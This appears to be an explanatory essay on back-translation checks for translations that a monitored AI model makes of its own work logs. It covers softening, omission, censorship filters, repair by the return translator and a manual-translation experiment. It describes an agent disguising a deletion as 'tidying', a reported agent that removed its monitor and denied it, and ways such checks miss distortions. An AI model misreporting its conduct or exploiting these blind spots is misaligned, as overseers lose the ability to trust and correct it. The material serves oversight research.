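# Back-translation checks on translations produced by an untrusted AI model

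## What a back-translation check is and when an overseer would need one

A back-translation check tests a translation for someone who relies on it but cannot read both languages. One translator turns a text into another language, a second translates it back, and a reader compares the result with the original. If the two differ in meaning, at least one translator has probably made a mistake. Survey researchers have tested translated questionnaires this way since the 1960s, and users of translation software do it too. Deng, Mehandru and colleagues (2022) point out in *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* that these users usually know little or nothing of one of the two languages, and that both they and the researchers who study them have relied heavily on back-translation to get around this.

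The check matters for AI oversight when a model writes something its overseer cannot read. For example, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools) might look after a company's servers abroad and keep its work log in the language of the local staff. The overseer, the person or AI system that has to judge the agent's conduct, does not know that language, and the most readily available translator is the agent itself. The monitored model (the one under oversight) then writes both the original and the rendering, which is the translation the overseer reads. The original could also be a compressed shorthand, a formal notation, or the numerical state of a neural network, which no person can read unaided.

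Suppose that an honest bilingual would put one entry in the log into English like this:

> The backup failed twice. I deleted the old files without asking. The owner must be told.

The agent's own rendering is milder:

> The backup took a few attempts. I tidied the old files. The owner should be told.

An overseer skimming the second version would probably move on. It describes two failures as a few attempts and hints that the last one worked. It also describes deletion as tidying and turns an obligation to tell the owner into advice. These changes are softenings, which keep the content but give it less force, certainty, obligation or blame than the original. Leaving out "without asking" is an omission, and those were arguably the most important words in the entry because they record that the agent acted without permission. A rendering is faithful if an honest bilingual reader would say that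 it means the same as the original, and this one does not meet that standard.

Translators sometimes omit or soften things without meaning harm, but a monitored model may also misreport what it has done. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent assigned to migrate a program had removed its monitoring integration. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the agent then "falsely claimed to the user that it had not removed the monitor". An overseer who accepts such an agent's translation of its own log is relying on the source of that false denial.

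### The check step by step

1. The monitored model produces the original, *x*.
2. The outward translation, *T*, turns *x* into the rendering, *T*(*x*), in a language that the overseer reads.
3. The return translation, *B*, turns the rendering back into the language of the original. Its product, *B*(*T*(*x*)), is the back-translation.
4. Someone or something compares the back-translation with the original and assigns a distance, *d*(*x*, *B*(*T*(*x*))), which is zero when the comparison finds no difference and grows as the two texts diverge.
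5. The overseer accepts the rendering if *d*(*x*, *B*(*T*(*x*))) ≤ *e*, where *e* is a tolerance that the overseer has chosen beforehand.

Steps 4 and 5 make up the round-trip check. The formula does not specify what *d* measures, so it could be the share of words that differ, a score out of ten from an AI judge, or a careful reader's count of the places where the meaning has changed.

For the log entry, suppose that the return translator works literally and knows nothing about the original. The back-translation would then mean, in the log's language, "The backup took a few attempts. I tidied the old files. The owner should be told." A reader of that language who compares it with the original might list four errors: the failures, the deletion, the missing "without asking", and the weakened "must", so *d* = 4. The overseer correctly rejects the translation if *e* = 0 but accepts it if *e*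 = 4. A tolerance that seems modest for a long log could let through every important error in a short one, because a plain count gives the omission of "without asking" the same weight as a clumsy verb.

Of the three texts, the overseer reads only the rendering, but the check compares the other two, the source and the back-translated text. The distance between them depends on both the forward translation, *T*, and the back-translation, *B*. A large distance may be caused by either one, and a small distance is evidence that *T* is accurate only to the extent that *B* is literal and honest, which is a considerable assumption when the same model does both.

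### Where the method comes from

Brislin (1970), in *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research*, studied how psychologists could put the same questions to people who speak different languages and get comparable answers. Others had already tried back-translation. Coulthard (2013) recounts Brislin's study at length in *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires* before arguing against the method. He also mentions a 1963 survey in Laos whose investigator could find nobody competent to translate from English into Lao. The investigator had the questions translated from English to Thai to Lao and back through Thai, then revised the English questions where the back-translation differed from the original.

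Brislin advanced the method by testing the check itself. Ninety-four students at the University of Guam, who between them spoke ten languages besides English, translated or back-translated six essays of 300 words each. The student who translated an essay back into English never saw the original. A reader then compared the two English texts and listed "meaning errors", differences that might lead someone who read only one text to understand something different from someone who read only the other. For example, "hunger" in place of "food" might be a meaning error, depending on the context.

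This count of meaning errors is an early example of *d*, and Brislin also proposed values for *e*. He regarded a translation as good if a full set of six essays, totalling 1,800 words, had no more than 50 errors, or about eight per essay. He wanted a translated questionnaire to have no errors before anyone gave it to respondents, and expected this to take several rounds. Two readers who counted errors in the same back-translations agreed fairly well on how many there were, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.93 depending on the essay. They agreed less on which errors there were, with between 51% and 64% of the errors on the longer list also appearing on the shorter one. So *d* was partly a matter of judgement, even though both texts were in English and both readers were fluent.

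Brislin also had bilingual students check some of the translations directly against the originals, so the results could be compared with those from back-translation. Coulthard reports that the error counts from the two methods correlated at 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Translations that looked bad in back-translation did tend to be bad, but one count accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. One set of Palauan translations did very well on the direct check but came back as very poor English because the second translator had introduced errors. Back-translation also missed faults that trial runs with respondents revealed, and Brislin still recommended such trials even for a translation with no meaning errors left.

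The method still spread, and by 2011 Google Scholar listed 1,765 works that cited the paper. *Cross-cultural adaptation of health-related quality of life measures* (1993) included back-translation in a set of standard guidelines for health questionnaires. Lancaster University's *Back-translation* defines it as a cycle in which an independent linguist translates the measure back and experts in the original country examine the result, repeated until the meanings clearly converge.

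Back-translation was workable for questionnaires largely because the researcher had written the original, or at least had authority over it, and could change it. Brislin encouraged such changes, which he called "decentering". If an English phrase could not be translated into Chamorro, the researcher rewrote the English until it could. One personality questionnaire took three rounds of translation, six translators and more than 200 hours of work, and the English was changed along the way. An overseer checking an AI agent's log can ask the model to write future logs more plainly, but cannot rewrite an existing entry to make it easier to translate, because its exact content is the evidence.

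The translators were also different, because they had nothing to gain from getting the essays wrong. Brislin paid each student ten dollars and asked for the "ideas and meanings" of the text. He did wonder whether a translator's feelings about a text might interfere. Two of the essays were on art, two on child-rearing, and two on the intelligence of black and white people. He expected the essays on race to be the hardest to translate objectively, since all the students, as he put it, belonged to dark-skinned groups. Instead, those essays had the fewest errors and the art essays had the most, perhaps because the students had already met the race controversy in a psychology course, while the art essays were full of unfamiliar detail. This result is little evidence about deception, because the students had at most strong feelings about the text, not a reason to mislead the researcher. The count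 also included only errors that a reader found in the back-translations, so it would have missed any slant that disappeared when the text was translated back.

Coulthard, a professional translator of medical texts, makes a related complaint: back-translation grew up around amateur translators with imperfect English, and what it detects is a weak command of language. He tried it on a draft questionnaire by two expert translators. The back-translation raised no problem that the experts had not already discussed, and it missed many that they had. That is one small demonstration by a declared opponent of the method. Still, the point carries over uncomfortably well. A strong AI model working between two widely written languages is more like Coulthard's experts than like Brislin's students. If its rendering goes wrong in a way that matters, lack of skill is not the only suspect, and the experiments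 on Guam did not vary the translators' honesty at all. (In a language with little written material, or in a private notation, plain incompetence may still be the larger worry.)

### The two directions of the check

A questionnaire researcher can also compare the original with the back-translation themselves, whereas an overseer cannot. The researcher starts with a text in their own language, has it translated into a language they cannot read, and then has it translated back, so they can read both texts. The overseer starts with a text they cannot read. The model translates it into the overseer's language, and the back-translation returns it to the original language, so both texts to be compared are in a language the overseer does not know.

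| | Questionnaire researcher | Overseer checking a log | Overseer using test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting text | A questionnaire in English | The model's log, in an unreadable language | English sentences of the overseer's own |
| First translation | Into the unreadable language | *T*, into English | *B*, into the log's language |
| Second translation | Back into English | *B*, back into the log's language | *T*, back into English |
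| Language of the comparison | English | The log's language | English |
| Who can compare | The researcher | Someone or something else | The overseer |

Translation in hospitals runs in both directions. Deng and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians in the United States about how they talk with patients across a language barrier. The clinicians frequently asked an interpreter to repeat back what the patient had just been told, and often compared the time the interpreter spent on each version. To the extent that this works, it is because the clinician knows what the instruction was. It works much less well when the patient is the one speaking, because the clinician has only the interpreter's English and can't judge the result if the interpreter puts it back into the patient's language. The patient can judge it, because they know what they said, and they want the clinician to understand it.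 With an agent's log, the party in the patient's position is the monitored model, which an overseer would not want to rely on to judge the translation.

So the overseer has to delegate the comparison. The delegate might be a person who reads the log's language, a program that scores the overlap between two strings of words, or a second AI model acting as judge. The overseer cannot inspect the compared texts, so they must trust the delegate's *d*. If the result for the log entry is "distance 1, within tolerance", the overseer cannot tell whether the one error was a misplaced comma or the loss of "without asking".

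Delegating the check may also make back-translation unnecessary. A delegate who reads both English and the log's language can compare the translation with the original directly, without a back-translation that could add errors of its own or hide errors in the translation. Most AI judges that can read a given human language can also read English. The best argument for back-translating anyway is convenience, since two texts in the same language are easier to compare. Brislin's bilingual students found direct comparison slow and difficult, and were unsure what to count as an error, but a capable AI judge may not have the same difficulty. The case for back-translation is stronger when no trusted reader of both languages is available, and strongest when only the monitored model can interpret the original.

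An overseer can return to the researcher's position by starting with their own sentences. The overseer writes a sentence *s* in English, *B* translates it into the log's language, *T* translates it back, and the overseer compares *s* with *T*(*B*(*s*)). The overseer can read both texts, so they don't need a delegate. A test sentence such as "I deleted the old files without asking" would give some idea of whether the model can preserve the deletion and the missing permission in both translations.

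A good test result would not show the overseer what the model did with the log. The students on Guam were presumably honest, and their error counts still varied with the subject of the essay, so a good result on one kind of text is only a rough guide to another. It is a less reliable guide when the translator is dishonest. The overseer's invented sentence about deleted files reveals no real wrongdoing, so a model could translate it perfectly and still soften the entry that records a real deletion. The text being translated also differs. In the test, *T* works on a sentence that *B* has just produced from tidy English, whereas in the log it works on whatever the model wrote in the middle of a job, with its abbreviations and references to earlier steps. The value of good test results depends on how closely the test sentences resemble real entries and whether the model can tell them apart.

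## The outward translation: how content gets omitted or softened

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an error scheme that professional graders use, has about 200 subcategories of translation error in its full version. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) argue that even the shorter version is too complicated for graders to apply consistently. An overseer can use just five categories: omission, softening, alteration of a fact, addition and open refusal.

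The table applies them to the log entry about the backup, which really means "The backup failed twice. I deleted the old files without asking. The owner must be told." The last column describes what an honest, literal return translator would produce from the rendering alone.

| Distortion | What the rendering says | How the back-translation differs from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of a phrase | "I deleted the old files." | Nothing corresponds to "without asking" |
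| Omission of a sentence | "The backup failed twice. The owner must be told." | The deletion is missing |
| Softened obligation | "The owner should be told." | Advice replaces a duty |
| Softened certainty | "The backup seems to have failed twice." | A doubt appears that the agent never expressed |
| Softened severity | "I tidied the old files." | Tidying replaces deletion |
| Softened agency | "The old files were deleted without asking." | Nobody in particular did it |
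| Alteration | "The backup failed once." | The number is wrong |
| Addition | "I deleted the old files, which were duplicates, without asking." | An excuse appears that the original lacks |
| Open refusal | "I can't translate this entry." | A refusal replaces the entry |

Each distortion appears as a difference between the original and the back-translation, as long as the return translator doesn't guess at what the original meant.

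The overseer is in a worse position because the translation alone gives no sign of an omission. Under the annotation guide in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), graders mark an omission only in the source text, since the translation contains no words to mark. An omission can also change the meaning of the remaining sentences. If the translation leaves out the deletion, "The owner must be told" seems to refer to the failed backup. Dropping a condition can be just as bad. "The files can be restored if nobody overwrites the disk" becomes a promise without its second half.

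How a grader classifies softening affects how much it counts. MQM lists "unjustified euphemism" as a kind of mistranslation, which Popov and colleagues find counterintuitive because they would expect it under style. In an agent's log, writing "tidied" for "deleted" is an error of meaning, though style may be a reasonable category for euphemism in a novel. A grader who files the log error under style may well give it less weight. When Popov and colleagues had professional translators grade English-to-Russian machine translations, errors of meaning averaged 3.9 on a five-point severity scale, compared with 2.7 for errors of form.

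Unlike omissions, additions and alterations leave something on the page that might look odd. Transius, a centre for legal translation at the University of Geneva, lists "opposite meaning" and "incorrect data" among its error types, alongside unjustified omissions and additions. But a reader could easily mistake an addition for part of the original. The GDELT Project's post *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"* describes language models that insert commentary into translated news. In its example, a Russian government statement about Ukraine is followed by a sentence calling the statement false, with nothing to show that the model added it. The post is a practitioner's account and gives no counts.

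An open refusal is the least misleading of the five, because the overseer knows that something is missing. Some refusals are less obvious. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes models that were asked only to repeat a text, not translate it. Some agreed to repeat all of it but stopped partway. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, replaced a passage about Taiwan with a statement that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China, without indicating that it was refusing.

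A slanted translation could come from a rule the system's operator imposed, a habit the model acquired in training, or a strategy of the model's own, and each would distort different texts.

### Rules imposed by an operator

The clearest evidence of deliberate omission comes from the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto that studies internet censorship. In *Lost in Translation*, Ruo, Knockel and Reichert (2024) describe tests they ran between September and November 2023 on five translation services available in China (Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Youdao and Microsoft's Bing). They had each service translate into English text containing names and phrases from earlier studies of Chinese censorship. They found 11,634 rules across the five services that made a service withhold part or all of a translation. The rules mostly concerned politics and religion, including the Tiananmen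 Square massacre, the Falun Gong movement and nicknames for Xi Jinping.

Only Alibaba displayed an error message. The other four services withheld text silently. Baidu and Youdao removed the line or sentence that contained the forbidden phrase, and Bing returned a blank output. Tencent usually removed a line or sentence, but 15 of its rules, all involving references to Xi, blanked the whole output. Users would presumably notice a blank output even without an explanation, but they would have much more trouble noticing one missing sentence in the middle of a long article.

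The silence also made the omissions awkward to measure, because an empty output could mean that the connection had timed out. The researchers therefore ended each input with a line containing a long string of digits, which the services copied unchanged. If the digits came back and the test line did not, the service had finished translating and had left the line out. This did not work on Bing, which blanked the digits too, so there the researchers counted lines. An output with as many lines as the input, even if they were all blank, showed that Bing had processed the whole text. (An overseer could number the lines of a log for much the same purpose. That would expose a missing line, but not a missing phrase or a milder verb.)

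When a text vanished, the researchers tested parts of it until they isolated the trigger. For example, Baidu suppressed the name of the South Korean actor Jo Jung-suk because of its last character, which looks like a person carrying grain on both shoulders. People in China use the character to mock a story Xi told about his youth. A rule like this matches characters regardless of what the sentence means, so it will block some innocent text, such as the actor's name, and miss criticism that uses unlisted words.

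A rule can also apply in only one direction. The researchers used Google Translate to put the blocked phrases into English, then asked each service to translate the English into Chinese. Alibaba and Bing screened the text they received but not the Chinese text they produced. Baidu and Tencent screened both with the same rules, and Youdao screened the two differently. Testing Bing only from English into Chinese would therefore have revealed little about what it did to Chinese originals.

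These tests are now three years old, and such lists change. Between 4% and 5% of Tencent's rules had already stopped working when the researchers checked them again. Some newer systems also censor more visibly. Sharkey (2025), in *Translation and Ideology in the Age of AI*, describes asking DeepSeek in April 2025 to translate a poem by the Taiwanese writer Tseng Kuei-hai. The model produced a competent English version, ending with a call to embrace democracy and freedom, but within seconds a stock apology replaced it. DeepSeek also translated an article that blamed NATO's expansion for the war in Ukraine, but declined to translate a comparable article that supported NATO.

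The form of a refusal is some evidence of its cause. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, studied how 14 models described political figures. They assume that error messages and word-for-word identical refusals come from a filter the operator has placed around the model, and that refusals in varying words come from the model's own training. This assumption fits the poem well, since DeepSeek had translated the text before something deleted it.

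Counting refusals would still miss much of the suppression. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) covers 646 politically sensitive topics, of which only 12 drew an error or an empty answer from DeepSeek. Other answers left out sensitive points that the model had included in its reasoning. The study tested answers to questions, so it doesn't establish that DeepSeek leaves out such points when translating. Its findings do make it harder to tell an operator's rule from a model's habit, because an operator can impose a policy through training as well as through a filter.

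### Habits from training

Developers train language models to avoid offensive and dangerous output, and the models may apply that training to text they are only supposed to pass on. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, tested this within a single language. They collected 23,347 English sentences containing expressions ranging from slang to slurs, and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase each one three times. They gave no instruction about tone. The model openly refused only 232 times in 70,041 attempts, or about once in 300.

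The paraphrases were often much milder than the originals. Ten linguists, all native English speakers, sorted a sample of sentences into four classes (formal or polite, informal, derogatory, and taboo) without knowing which were originals and which were paraphrases.

| Class of the original | Paraphrases that stayed in the class | Average shift, in classes |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | 87.1% | 0.16 towards harsher |
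| Informal | 51.8% | 0.38 towards milder |
| Derogatory | 37.9% | 0.87 towards milder |
| Taboo | 15.6% | 1.7 towards milder |

A statistical test firmly rejected rater inconsistency alone as the explanation for this movement. Inconsistency would produce some of it even if the model had changed nothing, because a taboo sentence can only move down the scale, but it should move about as many sentences up as down overall.

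One of the original sentences was a question about HIV risk that addressed the reader with an anti-gay slur. The paraphrases kept the question but dropped the slur, opening instead with "Hello, individual" or "Hey there". An overseer would want to know about the hostility, especially if an agent had directed it at a colleague, but removing a slur is different from describing a deletion as tidying. The study is good evidence that a model can soften text without being asked to and without flagging the change, but weaker evidence that a model will understate what somebody did.

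Political language comes closer to that, since word choice often assigns blame. *Comparative Analysis of Ideological Moderation and Bias in LLM Translation* (Levit, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Pshititsky, 2026) compares controversial Hebrew and English texts with translations between the two languages by ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0. It looks at terms such as "terrorist", "militant" and "Judea and Samaria". Claude's and Gemini's translations stayed closer to the originals. ChatGPT-4's translations leaned left from Hebrew into English and right from English into Hebrew.

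If translations in the two directions lean opposite ways, a back-translation check could miss a softened word, because the second translation could undo the change. For example, a Hebrew "terrorist" might become "militant" in English and then "terrorist" again in Hebrew. The back-translation would match the original, even though the overseer had read a milder word.

Training can slant a model's translations even when nobody intended to make the model polite. Sharkey used DeepL, a translation program, on a German story in which a young man remembers his mother cooking for him at half past two in the morning. In DeepL's translation of the next sentence, he "took it for granted". When Sharkey changed the mother to a father and left that sentence alone, DeepL wrote that the son "thought it was completely natural". Only the first version makes the son sound ungrateful. Sharkey attributes the difference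 to associations in the human translations that DeepL learned from. This is a single example, but an overseer might overlook such a small shift in blame.

More recent models do not all behave alike. *Lost – or Filtered – in Translation* (2026), a talk given at Tilburg in July, compared how Google Translate and three generations of Gemini translated hate speech in English film and television subtitles into Italian. Google Translate did not soften the hate speech. Early versions of Gemini deflected or neutralised it, while the latest refused to translate it. The comparison was qualitative and used a selected set of subtitles. Both products come from Google, so a company-wide rule about translation is unlikely to explain Gemini's behaviour. The change from softening to refusal also helps an overseer, because a refusal is visible.

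Sharkey found the opposite trend in ChatGPT. In 2023, GPT-4 refused 14 of 33 requests for translations with a stated ideological slant, such as a feminist or a fascist one. In 2025, GPT-4o refused 2 of 41. Those requests asked for distortion, so the results reveal little about plain translation, but they show how quickly one developer's models can change. Extra training can also reduce refusals. According to *Translate, then Detect* (2025), safety-trained models sometimes declined to translate toxic text, and a model with further training in translation refused less often.

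It is easy to exaggerate how often models omit or soften content. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, 1,357 harmful passages to translate. On average, an automatic classifier still judged 51% of the outputs harmful, the highest rate among nine tasks, ahead of summarising at 40% and polishing at 32%. Chu and colleagues regard the 51% as a failure because they think a model should decline such material, but an overseer would want the figure to be as close as possible to 100%. The other 49% is harder to interpret, because refusals, softened translations and harmful translations that the classifier missed would all count as harmless.

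Developers of translation systems also tend to test for the opposite of softening. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which presents a translation system for 1,600 languages, includes a check for "added toxicity". The check flags a translation that is more toxic than its source, so a translation that left out every threat and insult in the original would pass.

Omissions can also be ordinary mistakes. Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026), in *From Outliers to Errors*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 translate 1,700 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali, an ancient Indian language. A program picked out the 1,203 translations furthest from three published human versions, and a panel of other AI models found 169 major errors in them. The most common kind was omission or truncation, with 52 cases, 48 of them by Grok. In another 22 cases, translations confused who did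 what to whom, and 18 errors involved negation or polarity.

A censor would seem to gain little from omitting most of these passages, so ordinary failure is the most likely explanation. The method also probably favours omissions over softenings, because a missing sentence moves a translation far from the human versions, while replacing "must" with "should" barely moves it. Softenings were therefore less likely to reach the panel.

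*What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) reports that language models are prone to significant omissions when the input exceeds about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words. An agent running overnight could easily write a log longer than that.

### A strategy of the model

A further worry in oversight is that the model distorts the translation because it has something to gain. The studies above document rules set by operators and habits from training, but not a model deliberately mistranslating a record of its own conduct to mislead an overseer. That is an assumption, though not a far-fetched one after an OpenAI agent removed its monitoring and denied having done so. The denial was a false report, not a false translation, but the motive could be the same.

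If the assumption is right, the distortions should vary with the consequences for the model. An operator's rule will usually apply every time a listed phrase appears, whoever wrote it. A habit from training is less regular, but it should still affect a stranger's text on the same subject. A strategic translator could soften only its own log. It would also have reason to write a softer word like "tidied" rather than leave a gap, since a plausible sentence attracts less attention than a missing one.

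The overseer can test for softening by giving the model the same log entry twice, once as its own and once as an unrelated agent's, and having a trusted bilingual compare the two translations. Softening only the first would be suspicious but not conclusive, because a model that has learned to sound competent and reassuring might play down its own failures out of habit, without planning to deceive anyone. Equal treatment would also be inconclusive, because the model might have recognised the test.

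Honest mistakes make a strategy even harder to identify. Professional translators working for Popov and colleagues graded passages translated by seven leading systems from 2024 and one human translator. They spent a median of more than six minutes on each passage and found an average of 1.6 errors of meaning per passage. If an overseer finds "tidied" in place of "deleted" once, an honest translator might have written the same thing. But if it happened in forty entries, and only where the agent was at fault, it would be hard to explain by chance.

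## The return translation: which errors stay visible and which are repaired

An honest return translator can still hide an error. Suppose the return translator is separate from the monitored model, has never seen the original, and has no reason to conceal anything. The English translation it receives ends with "The owner should be told", where the original log entry has "must". The return translator may keep the weaker word, in which case comparing the back-translation with the original exposes the error. It may instead repair the error by writing the equivalent of "The owner must be told". The back-translation then matches the original, but the overseer's English still has "should". Or it may garble the sentence as something like "The owner must have told", which matches neither version.

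Repair defeats the check completely for the repaired word. If *r* is the faithful rendering and *r′* the softened one, repair means that *B*(*r′*) = *B*(*r*). The two back-translations are then equally distant from the original under any choice of *d*, and even a perfect reader cannot tell from them which rendering the overseer received. Garbling is less harmful because it at least increases the distance.

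Sinaiko and Brislin (1973), in *Evaluating Language Translations*, had 12 translators put American aircraft manuals into Vietnamese and back. Their list of errors included garbling, defined as three or more words that nobody could understand. They warned that "a good back translator can 'correct' a poor translation". Error counts from back-translation still ranked three translations of a helicopter manual in the same order as a comprehension test did. In that test, 68 Vietnamese airmen each answered ten questions about one of the translations, and the average scores were 6.1, 4.3 and 2.6. But an overseer may need to know whether one word in one entry is right, and a good ranking of whole documents gives little assurance about that.

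The return translator introduces some of the errors in a back-translation. *SemMT* (2020) reports a manual analysis of 500 English sentences that software had translated into Chinese and back. It found 265 mistranslations, of which 148 involved plurals. Of the other 117, 87 arose in the translation into Chinese and 30 in the translation back into English, so the return step caused about a quarter of them. Translation software has improved a great deal since then, but any remaining errors in the return step still cause false alarms.

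An error can also disappear without any guesswork by the return translator. Behr and Hanke (2019) give an example from a survey whose English version contains "I have felt downhearted and depressed". The German translation used "depressiv", which suggests the illness more than a low mood. The back-translation reasonably used "depressed", but English uses that word for both meanings, so the difference vanished. The same would happen to a softened obligation if the log's language had one ordinary verb for both "must" and "should". In *Assessing the use of back translation*, Behr compared the method with native speakers' checks of the translation itself and concluded that back-translation finds some problems, raises quite a few false alarms and misses many other problems.

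Back-translation can also hide words that the outward translator left untranslated. *Quality Estimation via Backtranslation at the WMT 2022 Quality Estimation Task* (Agrawal, Salehi and colleagues, 2022) shows a Czech translation that begins with the English word "Promulgate". Human graders placed the translation among the worst 5% in its set, but the back-translation begins with "Promulgate", just as the original does. An overseer would probably notice a foreign word in an English rendering, so this failure is less dangerous than a fluent "should".

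### Why a translator repairs errors

Translators normally try to write what the author probably meant, but a back-translator has to resist that instinct. Bible back-translators who follow the guidelines on Door43 translate a command as a command, "rather than a suggestion or request". They translate an idiom word for word and add its meaning in brackets, as in "he kicked the bucket (he died)", and they keep the punctuation. The result may be clumsy in places, but it shows the checker what the translation contains.

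A language model has a comparable tendency because of how it produces text. It writes the back-translation one word, or piece of a word, at a time. If the words are *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on, the model chooses each one according to a probability

*P*(*b*ₜ | *r*, *b*₁, …, *b*ₜ₋₁),

which depends on both the rendering, *r*, and the words it has already written. What the model learned in training determines how it combines the two. After "The owner", a model that has read thousands of maintenance logs may strongly favour "must be told", and a "should" in the rendering has to overcome that preference.

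Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much the source text and the words already written each contributed to every new word in small English-to-French models. The two shares added up to 1. The source's share was 1 for the first word and declined as the sentence went on. When the researchers forced a translation to begin with words from an unrelated sentence, the source's share fell sharply, even if they supplied only one such word. But models trained on more data relied more on the source, so more training does not necessarily lead to more repair, and the effect depends on what the training examples reinforce.

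Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, found that recent translation models cope far better than older ones with misspellings, abbreviations and other noise, even though none of the open language models they tested used techniques designed for that purpose. This ability to repair text helps users who make typing mistakes. In a back-translation check, however, the translator should reproduce the mistakes, and it has no reliable way to distinguish a slip it should ignore from a softening the overseer needs to know about.

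Memorised sentences are an extreme case. Raunak and Menezes (2022), in *Finding Memo*, studied an English-to-German model whose training data paired "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses" with German for just "Why study in Peru?". When they changed "Spanish" to "University", "Short" or "Summer", the German stayed the same. They found 520 such memorised sentences in a sample of 208,242. Changing one word in the later part of a memorised sentence left the translation the same about half the time, compared with 8% for changing the first word. Memorisation was more common among sentences that occurred several times in the training data. Putting an exclamation mark in front of the sentence produced a fresh translation for 339 of the 520.

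The best recent evidence suggests that a general-purpose model mostly passes on what it receives, even when the content is implausible. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models short lists of claims about Czech and Slovak subjects, some true and others deliberately false, and asked them to put the claims into sentences. An AI judge scored how faithfully the sentences followed the lists, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the false lists scored only 0.05 lower. Models did sometimes correct the input. One was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain and wrote 1620, the correct year. The task was not translation, but it is close enough to be informative. If general-purpose models rarely repair errors, repair should be a larger problem with a return translator specially trained on the kind of text it has to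 check.

### An experiment with farm-machinery manuals

*INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) tested an untrusted AI translator. Manufacturers of farm machinery publish manuals in 20 or more languages and rarely employ someone who can check each one. An engineer who reads English might have a model translate every version back into English, or use a direct check, in which the model reads the English and the translation together and reports any differences.

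Oksanen used the same small model, EuroLLM-1.7B-Instruct (1.7 billion parameters), for both jobs. The model did each job first as released and then after tuning, which was further training on manuals from one manufacturer, the Kverneland Group. The training text came from ten manuals, and the test text came from two others, for rotary rakes and seed drills.

The test consisted of 5,332 planted errors in 24 languages, each in a separate copy of a translated passage. The English version did not change. Simple rules produced the number and unit errors, and a second AI model planted the others. The table shows one example of each error type, put into English, and the percentage of errors each method exposed. Figures for the tuned model are averages over three training runs.

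| Error type | Example of the planted change | Errors | Back-translation, untuned | Back-translation, tuned | Direct check, untuned | Direct check, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "30 hours" becomes "300 hours" | 1,094 | 97% | 93% | 26% | 85% |
| Unit | "85 Nm" becomes "85 N" | 383 | 100% | 88% | 15% | 62% |
| Opposite word | "switch off" becomes "switch on" | 1,098 | 70% | 60% | 17% | 93% |
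| Weakened obligation | "must be" becomes "should be" | 756 | 94% | 30% | 20% | 96% |
| Removed negation | "must not be" becomes "may be" | 988 | 85% | 66% | 28% | 98% |
| Removed condition | "after cleaning" disappears | 1,013 | 54% | 56% | 3% | 97% |
| All types | | 5,332 | 81% | 65% | 19% | 91% |
| All except removed conditions | | 4,319 | 87% | 67% | 22% | 90% |

For back-translation, an error counted as exposed only if the return translator carried it into the English. A program searched the English for the planted wording or the correct wording, such as "should" or "must", and classed the sentence as garbled if it found neither. Oksanen did not count garbled sentences as detections, because a reviewer cannot tell a corrupted sentence from a mistake in the translation. Counting them would raise both totals in the last row, to 95% before tuning and 77% after, but the total would still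 fall by almost as much.

The last row leaves out removed conditions because the automatic measure for them was unreliable. Oksanen read 19 back-translations of passages with a removed condition and found the condition missing from every one, but the automatic measure agreed in only 42% of cases. The 54% and 56% in the table are therefore probably much too low.

### How tuning concealed weakened obligations

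The untuned model carried 94% of the weakened obligations through to the English, repaired 3% and garbled 3%. After tuning, it carried 30% through, repaired 62% and garbled 8%. For example, the English seed-drill manual reads "Used oil must be collected and disposed of." The Estonian version in the test had "should" in place of "must", but the tuned model translated it back as "Used oil must be collected and sent to a disposal company." An engineer comparing the two English sentences might question the mention of a disposal company, but would have no reason to suspect that the Estonian version was only a recommendation. The new ending differs from the manual's, so the model was not just reproducing a memorized sentence.

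The model did this despite instructions to preserve every number, unit, warning word, negation and condition, and not to "correct, complete or improve the content". Similarly, when Kochelka and colleagues told their models to treat every supplied fact as authoritative, the scores hardly changed. An overseer who relies on a prompt instruction to prevent repair is therefore taking a considerable risk.

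Oksanen also judged 117 of the back-translations without seeing which version of the model had produced them. The weakened obligation was visible in all nine relevant examples from the untuned model and in none of the nine from the tuned model. The samples are small, but the results agree with the program's count.

An AI judge, Cloudflare's Clef, missed the change almost entirely when it compared the back-translations with the English versions. Clef, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers, usually treated "must" and "should" as equivalent and agreed with Oksanen on only 44% of the items about obligations. With Clef as the reader, tuning appeared to improve detection by four points, so anyone using only Clef would have concluded that the tuned translator was safe.

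Standard measures of translation quality were misleading in the same direction. COMET, which uses a neural network to score a translation against its source and a reference version, rose from 80.0 to 84.9. chrF, which measures how many short letter sequences a translation shares with the reference, rose from 50.9 to 70.7. Most of the gain came from text that resembled the training manuals, where chrF rose from 52.6 to 83.0. On new text, it rose from 48.5 to 50.6. The share of back-translations that reproduced the English version word for word rose from 1.3% to 21.1%.

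Repairing an error raises these scores because the reference is the English original. When a translation has weakened "must" to "should", a back-translation that restores "must" shares more letters with the original than one that accurately gives "should". Oksanen also used chrF to choose which stage of the tuned model to keep, as an ordinary developer might, so the selection favoured versions that restored the English text.

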